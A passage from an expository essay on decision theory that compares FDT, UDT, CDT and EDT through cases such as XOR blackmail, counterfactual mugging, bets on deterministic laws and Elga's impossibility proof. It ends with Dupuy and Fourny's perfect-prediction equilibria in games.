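Under FDT, a person with termites loses $1,000,000 whichever policy she follows. Refusing is better only because of the worlds without termites, where a payer gets the letter and loses $1,000. A refuser who has received the letter knows she isn't in one of those worlds.

Scoring policies also provides the rule that was missing from Leong's treatment of Mary. Always backing the Yankees does better than the other policy that fits Arntzenius's story, so UDT recommends that Mary back the Yankees no matter what she has just heard.

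Fischer advises people facing an infallible predictor to ask in which world they would be better off. This advice looks worse here than in Newcomb's problem. Someone who has received the letter would be better off in the world where she pays and has no termites, so by Fischer's reasoning she should pay.

A defender of EDT can point out that, among people who receive the letter, everyone who pays loses $1,000 and everyone who refuses loses $1,000,000. Ahmed and Price make the same reply about Mary, and it again depends on comparing only people who have received the same news. In other cases, Eells defended EDT by arguing that if an agent knows her own motives well enough, her act gives her no further evidence about a hidden condition that influences them. That doesn't help here, because the letter connects paying with the absence of termites however well she knows herself. XOR blackmail is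 therefore a better test of EDT than Newcomb's problem, where FDT gives the same advice as EDT, as Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*.

### Should you pay for a benefit in another branch?

The obvious objection to paying Omega is that you know the coin landed tails, so you can't receive the $10,000 and gain nothing by paying. Schwarz makes a similar objection with a case of blackmail. You can avoid ruin by paying the blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, you should refuse because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

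Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. In their version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to a recipient who is holding the letter, knows that the blackmailer was wrong about her, and will lose $1,000,000 by refusing when she could lose $1,000 by paying.

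CDT also gives weight to worlds that an agent is certain are not actual, so the objection can't just be that the heads branch isn't actual. But CDT uses those worlds to work out what an act would cause from the agent's actual situation, whereas UDT counts the $10,000 in the heads branch as a reason to pay, even though paying after tails can't cause the agent to receive it.

The usual reply is to act on the policy you would have chosen in advance. Nesov notes that if you had known about Omega before the toss, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to pay. CDT recommends signing, because the contract would cause Omega to predict that you will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to act as if you had, which avoids the need for contracts. The argument resembles Nesov's advice about the oracle that charges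 for its predictions.

However, a contract changes what you have reason to do later. Once you have signed it, refusing costs you $1,000, so you should pay the $100. Without a contract, you don't have that reason. The calculation in advance shows that it is good to be someone who would pay. It shows that you should pay after tails only if the right act is whatever the best policy prescribes, and the two sides disagree about that.

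A commenter on Nesov's post tries to make the premise more attractive with a raffle. Two tickets are left, and one of them wins $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf for $100, and it loses. Another commenter agrees that you owe Bob the $100. But a third points out that you also have a friendship with Bob to preserve. Nesov's story excludes any such benefit.

It is also unclear how far in advance you should choose the policy. Another commenter imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability, before you meet either of them, that you will meet No-mega instead of Omega. Paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − p) as a policy and refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If you then meet Omega, you know No-mega isn't coming, but a strictly updateless agent still uses the old value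 of p. A commenter asks why anyone should prefer old probabilities to current ones. A defender of UDT can reply that No-mega is far less likely than Omega once you take the story as given, but this reply already relies on some of what you have learned.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett accepts that an agent should ignore some of her observations, but combines this with a causal theory of how policies affect predictions. Barnett sees ignoring them as a virtue when the agent needs to give reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker does. But a causal theory of policy choice has to include a time at which the policy is chosen. Soares and Fallenstein show that if the predictor examined the agent before that time, her policy comes too late to affect the prediction, and an agent who follows the theory gives in to the blackmailer again. FDT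 avoids this because it relies on logical dependence, which holds regardless of when the policy is chosen.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT gets better results, because people who follow it see full boxes and rarely face blackmail. Schwarz replies that among people who see a full box or receive a blackmailer's demand, those who follow CDT do better. They do worse only if we also count how often people get into each situation. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but denies that it tells an agent what to do once she is in the situation. The forum post *Coherent Care* draws a similar distinction between designing an agent and advising one, and prefers the design view. Another post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, keeps the same recommendations but presents them as cooperation with your past self. On that view, paying Omega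 is closer to keeping a promise than to getting the best outcome from where you are. This makes the choice to pay easier to understand without claiming that CDT miscalculates.

Schwarz also gives a case in which FDT makes its followers worse off. You know that having children would make you miserable, but your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist. So FDT recommends having them, which makes you miserable, while someone who follows CDT is not. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best when the outcome depends on the agent's own behaviour, so they could exclude this case, where it also depends on the father's. But the father's choice matters because it follows the agent's own reasoning, as the predictor's model does in Newcomb's problem.

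FDT also requires you to suppose that the mathematical function behind your choice has a different output, which is impossible. A mathematical function gives the same output for a given input in every possible world, so if its output is to refuse, there is no possible world in which its output is to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that the large box is full and that it is empty. Even an infallible predictor has to be right only in possible worlds, but FDT also requires the prediction to match your choice under an impossible supposition.

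## What if the predictor is a law of nature?

If the laws of nature are deterministic, even an ordinary choice can seem to require supposing something impossible. Kment calls a principle L deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey L and match at one time match at every time. So if L is true, L and yesterday's state of the universe together entail what you will do today. They amount to a forecast of your choice, even if nobody works it out.

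Fusco, who treats the laws as a predictor in this way, distinguishes being unsure whether L is true from not knowing what L implies about your choice. Even if you are confident that L is true, you won't know what it implies about your choice, because working that out would require a more detailed description of the past than you could hope to have.

If L is true, you make the same choice in every possible world that has the same past and in which L is also true. In that sense the true laws, whatever they are, are infallible. But you might be wrong about which laws are true, and if L is false, what L implies about your choice may be false too.

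### Breaking a law or changing the past

Suppose you have just kept your arm down, and you ask what would have happened if you had raised it. As the blog post *Decision-making under determinism* explains, you would like to hold both the laws of nature and the past fixed, because you influence neither. But under determinism, at least one of them would have to be different.

Lewis holds the past fixed and lets a law break, in what he calls a small miracle. *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft by Ahmed, illustrates this with a button on Nixon's washing machine that Nixon doesn't press. In the nearest world where he presses it, the miracle might be a single neuron firing just beforehand. The firing breaks a law of the actual world, but not of the world where it happens.

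The philosopher Cian Dorr argues that if Nixon had pressed the button, the laws of nature would have been the same, but the past would have been slightly different all the way back, perhaps only in the exact positions of some atoms.

Lewis and Dorr disagree about whether a forecast would keep its content or its truth if Nixon pressed the button. On Lewis's view, L and the past would still imply that he doesn't press it, so the forecast would be false. On Dorr's view, the past would have been different, and together with L it would imply that he presses the button, which is true.

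People don't usually think that if they had blinked, the laws of nature or the early universe would have been different, so both answers sound odd. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, report Dorr's defence of the answer that the early universe would have been different, which is that people care a great deal about what the laws are but hardly at all about the exact arrangement of atoms long ago. Which answer is right makes no difference to most decisions, but it does to two bets that Ahmed devised.

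### A bet on the past

You can raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of the actual world together entail that you keep it down. In Kment's version of the bet, you are certain that determinism is true, and the payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

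Since you are certain of determinism, you are certain that P is true if you keep your arm down and false if you raise it. EDT therefore assigns a value of −1 to raising your arm and 1 to keeping it down, so it recommends keeping it down.

For CDT, let c be your credence in P. P is about yesterday, so on Lewis's view its truth doesn't depend on what you do now. The scores are

U(raise) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

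U(keep down) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

CDT recommends raising your arm, which is worth $9 more whatever c is. If you know you will follow this advice, c is 0. You then expect to lose $1, and you also think you would have lost $10 by keeping your arm down. Raising your arm is like betting that you won't take the bet you are taking. Ahmed thinks CDT's advice is plainly bad, and Kment agrees.

CDT can value raising your arm so highly because it gives weight to winning the $10. You would win it only by raising your arm in a world where the past and the actual laws entail that you don't, which takes a miracle. P stays true in that world because it is about what the laws of the actual world imply, and those include the law the miracle breaks.

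The case looks so much like Newcomb's problem that Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, is not convinced that CDT is wrong here. P is in effect a forecast that you will keep your arm down. It would be good news if that forecast had been made, but you can't do anything about it now. The payoffs also have the same structure. If we add $10 to each, the truth of P is worth $11 and raising your arm is worth an extra $9, just as a full box in Newcomb's problem is worth $1,000,000 and the second box an extra $1,000.

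Schwarz suspects that Ahmed's presentation makes CDT look worse than it is. The easy way to settle the bet is to watch your arm, but then the payoff depends on your arm and not on the distant past, and CDT agrees that you should keep it down. The phrase "the actual world" can also mislead. You could hardly lose a bet that everything is just as it actually is. But if you had bet the other way, at least your bet would have been different, so it can seem that you would have won then too. Schwarz thinks we should specify which worlds count as wins before we trust our intuitions about such bets.

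These points weaken the case against CDT. Someone who already accepts that two-boxers will end up poorer has little reason to give up CDT over losing a dollar here.

### A bet on the laws

Schwarz finds the second bet much harder. You have strong evidence for a deterministic principle L, and you must either assert or deny it. You care only about saying something true. If you are 90% confident in L, it seems you should assert it.

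CDT, combined with Lewis's miracles, says otherwise:

| How things actually are | If you asserted L | If you denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and you assert it | you would be right | you would be right |
| L is true and you deny it | you would be wrong | you would be wrong |
| L is false | you would be wrong | you would be right |

The first row contains the surprise. If L is true and you assert it, then L and the past entail that you assert it. You could have denied it only if a miracle had broken L, in which case L would have been false and your denial correct. In the second row, you could have asserted L only if a miracle had made your assertion false. (In the last row, a small miracle would not ordinarily turn a false law into a true one.)

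Denying L is therefore never worse and sometimes better. If you think you are equally likely to assert or deny L whether or not it is true, asserting it scores 0.45 and denying it scores 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. Under EDT, asserting L scores 0.9 and denying it scores 0.1.

Dorr's view gives the intuitive answer to both bets without abandoning counterfactuals. In the first bet, if you had raised your arm, the past would have been different and P would have been false, so you should keep your arm down. In the second, if L is true, it would still have been true whatever you said, so you should assert it.

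Kment replies to Dorr by changing what the bet is about. Let P* be the proposition that the laws, together with the state the universe was *actually* in yesterday, entail that you keep your arm down. The payoffs are the same as before. P* specifies one particular state of the universe, so it doesn't vary with the past. It does depend on the laws, but Dorr holds those fixed. CDT then scores the acts at 11c − 1 and 11c − 10 again, and recommends raising your arm.

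Williamson and Sandgren describe a case closer to the bet on the laws. You are convinced that determinism is true and almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state. In a paper you are about to publish, you must endorse or deny the claim that it was in that state. Dorr's view avoids bad bets about the laws by accepting bad bets about history like this one. It implies that you would do no worse by denying the claim, because if you did, the past would have been different.

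Schwarz adds that Dorr's advice in the first bet departs from what makes CDT attractive. If you keep your arm down, P is true, but not *because* you kept it down. The act causes nothing good, so it is unclear why a causal decision theorist should recommend it.

### Elga's proof

Lewis's and Dorr's ways of supposing an act both have problems, and Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no way of supposing an act can do everything a causal decision theorist is likely to want. The proof covers theories that value an act by averaging the values of worlds, weighted by how probable each world is on the supposition that the agent performs the act. These include EDT and most versions of CDT.

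Let D be a deterministic theory in which the agent is more than 50% confident. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. Elga gives her two problems, in each of which she can raise her hand or not:

- In the first, raising her hand endorses D and not raising it denies D. She cares only about being right.
- In the second, she wants H to be true, which is worth M to her, and she slightly prefers not to raise her hand, which is worth T. She can't influence H, so this is a Newcomb problem in which H takes the place of the million.

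A causal decision theorist will probably want to raise her hand in the first problem and not in the second. The letters below stand for the probability of each combination on the supposition that she does the act:

| Supposed act | H and D | H, not D | neither | D, not H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | a | b | g | 0 |
| Doesn't raise it | 0 | d | f | e |

In the first problem, raising her hand is correct if D is true, which has probability a. Not raising it is correct if D is false, which has probability d + f. So she needs

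a > d + f

In the second, raising her hand is worth M(a + b), and not raising it is worth Md + T. If not raising it is to come out ahead however small T is compared with M, she needs

a + b ≤ d

These can't both hold. The second implies that a is no greater than d, so it can't be greater than d + f.

The proof depends on the two zeros. H and D together entail that she raises her hand, so no possible world contains H, D and a lowered hand. The other zero has the same explanation. As Fusco stresses, these combinations start with zero probability and must keep it even when the agent supposes that she acts differently.

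In Newcomb's problem, the agent can give weight to Full/Both because it is possible, even if she is certain it isn't actual. Elga's agent can't do the same with the laws, because if she supposes an act that conflicts with D's forecast, she must also suppose that D is false or that the past was different. Elga therefore requires D's forecast to be correct in every supposed world where D is true.

Without the zeros, both demands are easy to meet. The agent could be 90% confident in D and 50% confident in H whichever act she supposes, and treat the two as independent. Endorsing D would then score 0.9, against 0.1 for the alternative, and not raising her hand in the second problem would always be worth T more than raising it.

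Elga also proves that if the agent's credence in D is above 50%, she can't hold her credences in H and D both fixed while supposing each act. When she supposes that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is, so D is at most as probable as H. When she supposes that she doesn't, D can be true only if H is false, so D is at most as probable as not-H. If both credences stayed fixed, both limits would apply. The probabilities of H and not-H add up to 1, so D couldn't be more than 50% probable.

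Elga lists several ways out without endorsing any. One is to say that people do have some influence over the laws, which might be plausible if laws only summarise what happens. Another is to let what the agent holds fixed when she supposes an act depend on the decision, so that she holds the laws fixed when she bets on them and the past fixed in the Newcomb problem. Elga notes that it isn't obvious what such a theory should imply about decisions that combine the two.

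### Fusco's reply

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. Elga's agent starts both problems with the same credences, but they may differ by the time she acts. The payoffs can change what she expects to do, and this changes what she thinks a predictor has forecast.

In Fusco's example, an agent lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the forecast was that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it was that she would go. The agent starts out 75% confident that she will stay. Under CDT, the expected value of staying is $7.50 and that of going is $3.75, so the agent leans towards staying and becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken.

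In the second problem, a different predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if it forecast that she would stay, and another $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus whatever it forecast. Going is worth $5 more than staying, whatever she expects to do, so she gets on the bus and becomes more confident that the $20 isn't there. She started both problems with the same credences but ended with opposite ones.

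The philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation this way. His agent gradually becomes more confident that she will do whatever currently looks better than average. Fusco's own rule is more permissive. The agent may choose any option that looks at least as good as the alternatives once she is confident she will take it. Under this rule, she could also go to Secaucus for the $15.

Someone might object that the agent could face both offers at once, and she can't have two sets of credences. Fusco replies that the agent would then face a new problem with the payoffs added together. In the combined New Jersey case, going is better if she is more than 20% confident that she will go, but neither option dominates, so CDT has no prior commitment to either. Neither option dominates when Elga's two problems are combined either, unless the reward for not raising her hand is larger than the prize for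 being right about D.

That deals with the combined problem, but Fusco's reply has a difficulty with the separate ones. Elga's inequalities apply to every set of credences, including the one the agent ends up with. Fusco says that in the Newcomb problem it is better for the agent not to raise her hand, whatever she expects to do. For this to hold for all values of M and T, a + b ≤ d must be true for every set of credences she might move to. So endorsing D can at best tie with denying it, even when she is sure that she will endorse it.

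The New Jersey example avoids this because a mistaken forecast there costs the agent money. If the predictor forecast that she would stay and she goes to Secaucus, she finds nothing. In the bet on the laws, if D's forecast is mistaken, D is false, so a person who denies D wins. To recommend endorsing D, Fusco would need to change both what the agent believes and how she supposes an act. Fusco deliberately avoids saying whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, but the reply seems to need an answer.

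### Kment's mixed rule

Kment thinks CDT goes wrong by considering acts in worlds that conflict with facts the agent can't affect. He calls a fact unaffected if it is not an effect of the agent's decision. Unaffected facts normally include the whole past and the laws. In his view, an agent evaluating an act should assume that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts taken together.

If determinism is true, only the act you will actually perform is compatible with them. Assuming that raising your arm is compatible with the past and the laws then amounts to assuming that you will raise it, so the rule gives the same scores as EDT. If the unaffected facts leave your choice open, every option is compatible with them and the assumption rules nothing out, so the rule gives the same scores as CDT. An agent who isn't sure combines the two:

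K(A) = q · EV(A | settled) + (1 − q) · U(A | open)

Your choice is "settled" if the unaffected facts determine what you do, and "open" otherwise. The weight q is your credence that your choice is settled, given that A is compatible with the unaffected facts.

In the bet on the past, q is 1 and you should keep your arm down. In Newcomb's problem, Kment recommends one box if you are certain that your choice is settled, even if the predictor sometimes errs, and two boxes if you are certain it is open. The recommendation depends on whether the past and the laws could have led to a different choice, and the predictor's record affects only the size of the scores.

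For an agent who is unsure, the EDT part usually dominates. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, whether or not her choice is settled. If it is settled, the scores are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. If it is open, they are $500,000 and $501,000. One box comes out ahead if

979,000q > 1,000(1 − q)

which is true whenever q is more than about 0.001. A causal decision theorist who gives determinism even a small chance would therefore have to take one box. Kment presents the theory as getting Newcomb's problem right, but many two-boxers won't think it does.

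Kment considers a related objection about sudden jumps. Suppose an agent is certain that the past and the laws give one of her acts a chance of 0.99, then 0.999, then 0.9999, but do not settle which she performs. With a 99% accurate predictor and even odds on what is in the box, taking two boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher than taking one, whichever of these chances applies. Once she is certain that her choice is settled, taking one box is better by $979,000. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because her credences about the box, given that each act is compatible with the unaffected facts, jump at the same moment. This explains the jump, but someone who finds it unacceptable can take it as a reason not to assess acts on the assumption that they are compatible with those facts.

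The rule doesn't always endorse the theory you think most likely, either. In one of Kment's cases, you are certain that exactly one of three hypotheses is true:

| Hypothesis | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true, and L and the past entail that you deny L | 60% |
| L is true, and L and the past entail that you assert L | 10% |
| L is false, and the laws are indeterministic | 30% |

You are 70% confident in L. But when you evaluate asserting it, you set aside the first hypothesis, so the probability of L becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 1/4. When you evaluate denying it, you set aside the second, so the probability of not-L becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 1/3. Kment's rule therefore recommends denying L. He finds this plausible on reflection, but it conflicts with the intuition that made the bet on the laws troubling for CDT.

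### Keeping both the past and the laws

Williamson and Sandgren keep the past and the laws fixed by allowing impossible worlds, an idea they take from Daniel Nolan. In such a world, L is true, and L and the past together entail that you deny L, but you assert it anyway. Apart from this local impossibility, the world is as much like a possible one as it can be. On this view, if L is true, asserting it would always be right and denying it would always be wrong, so CDT recommends asserting L whenever you are more than 50% confident in it.

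Williamson and Sandgren offer a second solution for anyone who dislikes impossible worlds. A scientist who endorses L makes a claim about the actual world, and that claim stays true even if L would have been false had she said something else. But someone could offer her a bet on L itself that she wins by denying L if her denial would make L false. Williamson and Sandgren answer that this isn't a genuine decision, because how the outcomes depend on her acts would itself depend on what she does.

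Impossible worlds allow us to give weight to the combinations that Elga's proof sets at zero, so both of Elga's demands can be satisfied. But CDT then also counts impossible winnings. Williamson and Sandgren imagine a physicist telling you that L, if true, determines that you won't endorse it. Your credence in L is still high, so CDT with impossible worlds still recommends endorsing L, which they call absurd.

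To avoid it, they add a rule from an earlier paper. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) describes Simone, who is 99% confident in a proposition H about the past. She can bet on H, winning a car worth $10,000 if it is true and losing $10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws of nature together entail that she won't bet. CDT values the bet at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90, though she can't win the car without breaking a law of nature.

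Under their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, you ignore any combination of act and state that you know would break a law, scale up your credences in the remaining states, and then apply CDT. When Simone considers betting, the only state left is the one in which H is false, so the bet is worth −$10 and she should decline. In the bet on the past, raising your arm is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1. Usually you don't know which outcomes would break a law, so you ignore nothing and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

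With this addition, the theory no longer meets Elga's second demand. When the agent considers raising her hand, she ignores the cases where D is true and H is false, so H becomes more probable. If M is large enough, she should raise her hand. Sandgren and Williamson deny that this makes them evidential decision theorists, because they exclude an outcome only when aiming for it is futile, not because an act is bad news.

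James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, thinks that if the laws settle what you do, you don't face a decision, so you should consider only the cases in which the laws leave your action open. Kment objects with an example in which you bet on whether determinism is true. If it is true, betting on it wins $1,000,000 and betting against it loses $1,000,000. If it is false, betting on it pays nothing and betting against it pays $1. By Joyce's reasoning, you should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it to gain the $1, however confident you are that it is true.

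Sandgren and Williamson's objection to Joyce uses three acts and three states, with each state ruling out a different act. The first act would pay $100 in the state that rules it out and pays nothing in the other two. Each of the other acts pays $10 in both states that allow it. You have a real choice in every state, so Joyce can't set any state aside. CDT therefore recommends the first act if you are confident enough in the state that rules it out, even though the act pays nothing whenever you can perform it. The selective theory values the first act at $0 and the other two at $10 each.

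Kment objects to the selective theory by adding a coin to the bet on the past. Someone tossed the coin yesterday, and it had a 40% chance of landing heads. If you raise your arm, you win $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If you keep it down, you win $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. You are certain of determinism, so P is false if you raise your arm, and you win only if the coin landed heads. If you keep it down, P is true, and you win if the coin landed tails. Kment therefore values raising your arm at $0.40 and keeping it down at $0.60.

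Kment argues that the selective theory excludes no outcomes here and agrees with CDT, because either act could lead to a win or a loss without breaking a law. If c is again your credence in P, raising your arm scores 0.6c + 0.4 and keeping it down scores 0.6c. Excluding the unlawful combinations of act and state one by one doesn't help. With c at one half, raising your arm scores 4/7 and keeping it down 3/7. This rule removes wins that would break a law but still lets P affect how likely the remaining states are.

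Sandgren and Williamson also leave open how sure you must be that an outcome would break a law before you may ignore that outcome. If you have to be certain, someone who is only 99% sure that P settles her choice should still raise her arm to try for the $10. If high confidence is enough, a tiny change in confidence at the cut-off can reverse the advice.

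## What if the players in a game predict one another?

In most of the cases so far, one party predicts and another chooses, but in a game every player does both. What you should do depends on what you expect the other players to do, and they are trying to work out what you will do.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Rose and Colin sit in separate rooms, and each has to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has chosen. Rose's payoff comes first in each cell:

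| | Colin cooperates | Colin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Rose defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Nash equilibrium

The mathematician John Nash defined an equilibrium as a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing their own choice while everybody else's stayed the same. If sᵢ is what player i does, s₋ᵢ is what the others do and uᵢ is player i's payoff, then

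uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every alternative choice tᵢ.

The only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. If Colin defects, Rose gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If he cooperates, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. She does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true of Colin.

We can read Nash's definition as describing players who predict each other correctly, though it doesn't mention predictions. Rose and Colin each expect the other to defect, each responds in the best way, and both predictions are correct. Suppose Rose had cooperated instead. Nash's comparison keeps Colin's choice the same, so he still expects her to defect and defects himself, but his prediction is now wrong. Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, says that in the Nash approach, if a player had chosen differently,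 the others would still have anticipated her original choice. The players' predictions are therefore correct in the actual world but not counterfactually correct.

A two-boxer reasons this way about Newcomb's predictor. Lewis and others noticed that the two problems have the same structure, with the other player's choice taking the place of the money in the opaque box.

### Dupuy's proposal

In papers published in 1992 and 2000, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed a theory of games for people who think like one-boxers. The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny later developed it with him and others. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, states its two assumptions:

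- The players know one another's choices in every possible world. If Rose had chosen differently, Colin would have known that too.
- The players are rational in every possible world. If Rose had chosen differently, everybody, including Rose, would still have been acting rationally.

The players' predictions are then infallible, at least in every world the theory counts as possible. Rose can no longer ask what she would get by surprising Colin, because there is no possible world in which she does.

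Douglas Hofstadter had reached a similar conclusion in 1983. He argued that if the prisoner's dilemma has a rational answer, two ideal reasoners will both find it and make the same choice. Each gets more if both cooperate than if both defect, so they should cooperate. This argument works only in symmetric games, where the players have the same options and payoffs. Fourny wanted a method that would also work in other games.

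### Striking out outcomes

Fourny's perfectly transparent equilibrium applies to games in which everybody chooses at once, nobody randomises and no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. To find it, you repeat these steps:

1. For each option a player has, find the worst payoff it could bring among the outcomes that remain.
2. Take the best of these worst payoffs. This is the player's threshold, the amount she can guarantee herself.
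3. Strike out every outcome that gives any player less than that player's threshold.
4. Start again with the remaining outcomes, ignoring any option that has none left.

If a single outcome survives however often you repeat the steps, it is the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma the thresholds are the same for both players:

| Round | Outcomes at the start | Worst payoff from cooperating | Worst payoff from defecting | Threshold | Struck out |
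|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 5) and (5, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 3) and (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 3 | no outcomes left | 3 | nothing |

The first round removes outcomes that nobody could knowingly and rationally bring about. For example, if Rose cooperates knowing that Colin will defect, she gets 0, although defecting would have guaranteed her at least 1.

The second round relies on what would have happened in other worlds. Suppose both players defect and Rose gets 1. If she had cooperated, both players would have been rational and known the result. The result could not have been (0, 5), because the first round showed that cooperating there is irrational for Rose. It would therefore have been (3, 3), giving her 3 instead of 1, so defecting is irrational for her.

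This agrees with Fourny's formal definition. If S₀ is the set of all outcomes, an outcome belongs to Sₖ when

uᵢ(outcome) ≥ max min uᵢ

for every player i. The minimum is over the outcomes in Sₖ₋₁ that contain a given option of player i, and the maximum is over the options that still have such outcomes. Here S₁ contains mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and every later set contains only mutual cooperation, since 3 ≥ 3.

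The surviving outcome is one that the players would still bring about if they all foresaw it, so it resembles a consistent announcement. But whether an announcement is consistent depends on how the players reason. If an oracle told two players that they would both defect, they would do so if they reasoned as Nash did. Fourny's players would not defect, because each would think that if they had cooperated, the other would have cooperated too.

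The procedure can also strike out every outcome. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Colin goes straight | Colin swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Rose goes straight | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Rose swerves | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Swerving guarantees each player at least 1, so the first round removes the crash. Going straight now seems to guarantee Rose 3, because the only remaining outcome in which she goes straight is the one in which Colin swerves. The same is true for Colin. Both thresholds rise to 3, but no outcome gives both players that much, so no outcomes remain. Players who are always rational and can't be surprised could not play this game. Fourny reports that about 9 million of 12 million games with three options for each player did have an equilibrium.

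### Taking turns

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) applies the same assumptions to games in which players take turns and can see all earlier moves. In one example, Peter, a baker, can give Mary a loaf of bread, and she can then pay him or not. If he keeps the bread, both get 0. If he hands it over and she pays, both get 1. If she doesn't pay, she gets 2 and he gets −1.

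Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which starts with the last choice. Once Mary has the bread, she does better by not paying. Peter foresees this and keeps the bread, so both get 0.

The perfect prediction equilibrium starts from the first choice instead and uses two rules. The first rule removes an outcome if a player who foresaw it would leave the path to it by making a move that leads only to outcomes he prefers. Under the second rule, a player makes a move if all its remaining outcomes are better for him than any remaining outcome of his other moves. Peter would keep the bread if he foresaw that Mary wouldn't pay, so the first rule removes that outcome. Handing over the bread then leads only to a payoff of 1, so he hands it over, and Mary pays.

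The same rules apply in a longer game called take-or-leave. A referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and Peter and Mary take turns to take the pile or leave it. In this version, the player who doesn't take the pile also gets a little more as the game goes on:

| Turn | Who can take | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Mary | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Peter | 3 | 1 |
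| 4 | Mary | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | Peter | 5 | 3 |

Under backward induction, Mary would take the pile on turn 4, so Peter would take it on turn 3, so Mary would take it on turn 2, so Peter takes the first dollar. In the perfect prediction equilibrium, Mary can't take the pile on turn 2, because Peter would have foreseen it and taken the dollar on turn 1. Every other outcome after turn 1 gives him more than 1, so he leaves the dollar. The same reasoning rules out Mary taking the pile on turn 4, and the game reaches turn 5, where Peter gets 5 and Mary gets 3.

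Fourny and colleagues think their method avoids a puzzle about backward induction. Peter takes the first dollar because of what a rational Mary would do if he left it. But if rational players always take the first dollar, Mary would have reason to doubt Peter's rationality if she ever got a turn. Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction, and Stalnaker denied it. Joseph Halpern showed that both were right, because they interpreted "if this player were to reach this point, she would be rational" differently. That statement can be read as a counterfactual or as a claim that is automatically true when nobody reaches that point. The perfect prediction equilibrium needs neither interpretation, since it doesn't specify how players would behave at points they never reach.

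### An unwelcome guest

The bread example makes Mary's reasoning look attractive, because she prefers paying for the bread to not getting any. But suppose Peter is deciding whether to come to dinner, and Mary would rather he stayed at home. If he comes, she can serve him a good meal or a bad one:

| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stays at home | 0 | 3 |
| Peter comes, bad meal | −1 | 2 |
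| Peter comes, good meal | 1 | 1 |

Peter's payoffs are the same as in the bread example, so the rules again remove his worst outcome. He comes to dinner and Mary serves him a good meal, which is her worst outcome. Her best outcome is the one under backward induction, where Peter expects a bad meal and stays at home.

Mary could reason that if she had been going to serve a bad meal, Peter would have foreseen it and stayed away. That seems to be an excellent reason to serve one, and updateless decision theory would recommend it as a policy. But the first rule excludes the bad meal because Peter would not come to eat it, whether or not Mary would welcome his absence, and this leaves her only one option. The theory containing this rule therefore lets a player count the effect of her choice on other people's predictions, but also stops her from making any choice that would have prevented her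 from getting the chance to make it.

### What Dupuy's assumptions guarantee

Dupuy conjectured in 2000 that his equilibrium always exists, is unique and is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome is better for some players without being worse for others. Fourny and colleagues proved all three properties for games in which players take turns, but the equilibrium may not exist when players choose at the same time. Fourny later defined a more general equilibrium for games in which players can see some earlier choices but not others. It includes the equilibria for turn-taking and simultaneous games as special cases.

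| Type of game | Does an equilibrium always exist? | Is there at most one? | Is it Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players take turns and see every move | yes | yes | yes |
| Players choose simultaneously | no | yes | yes, if it exists |
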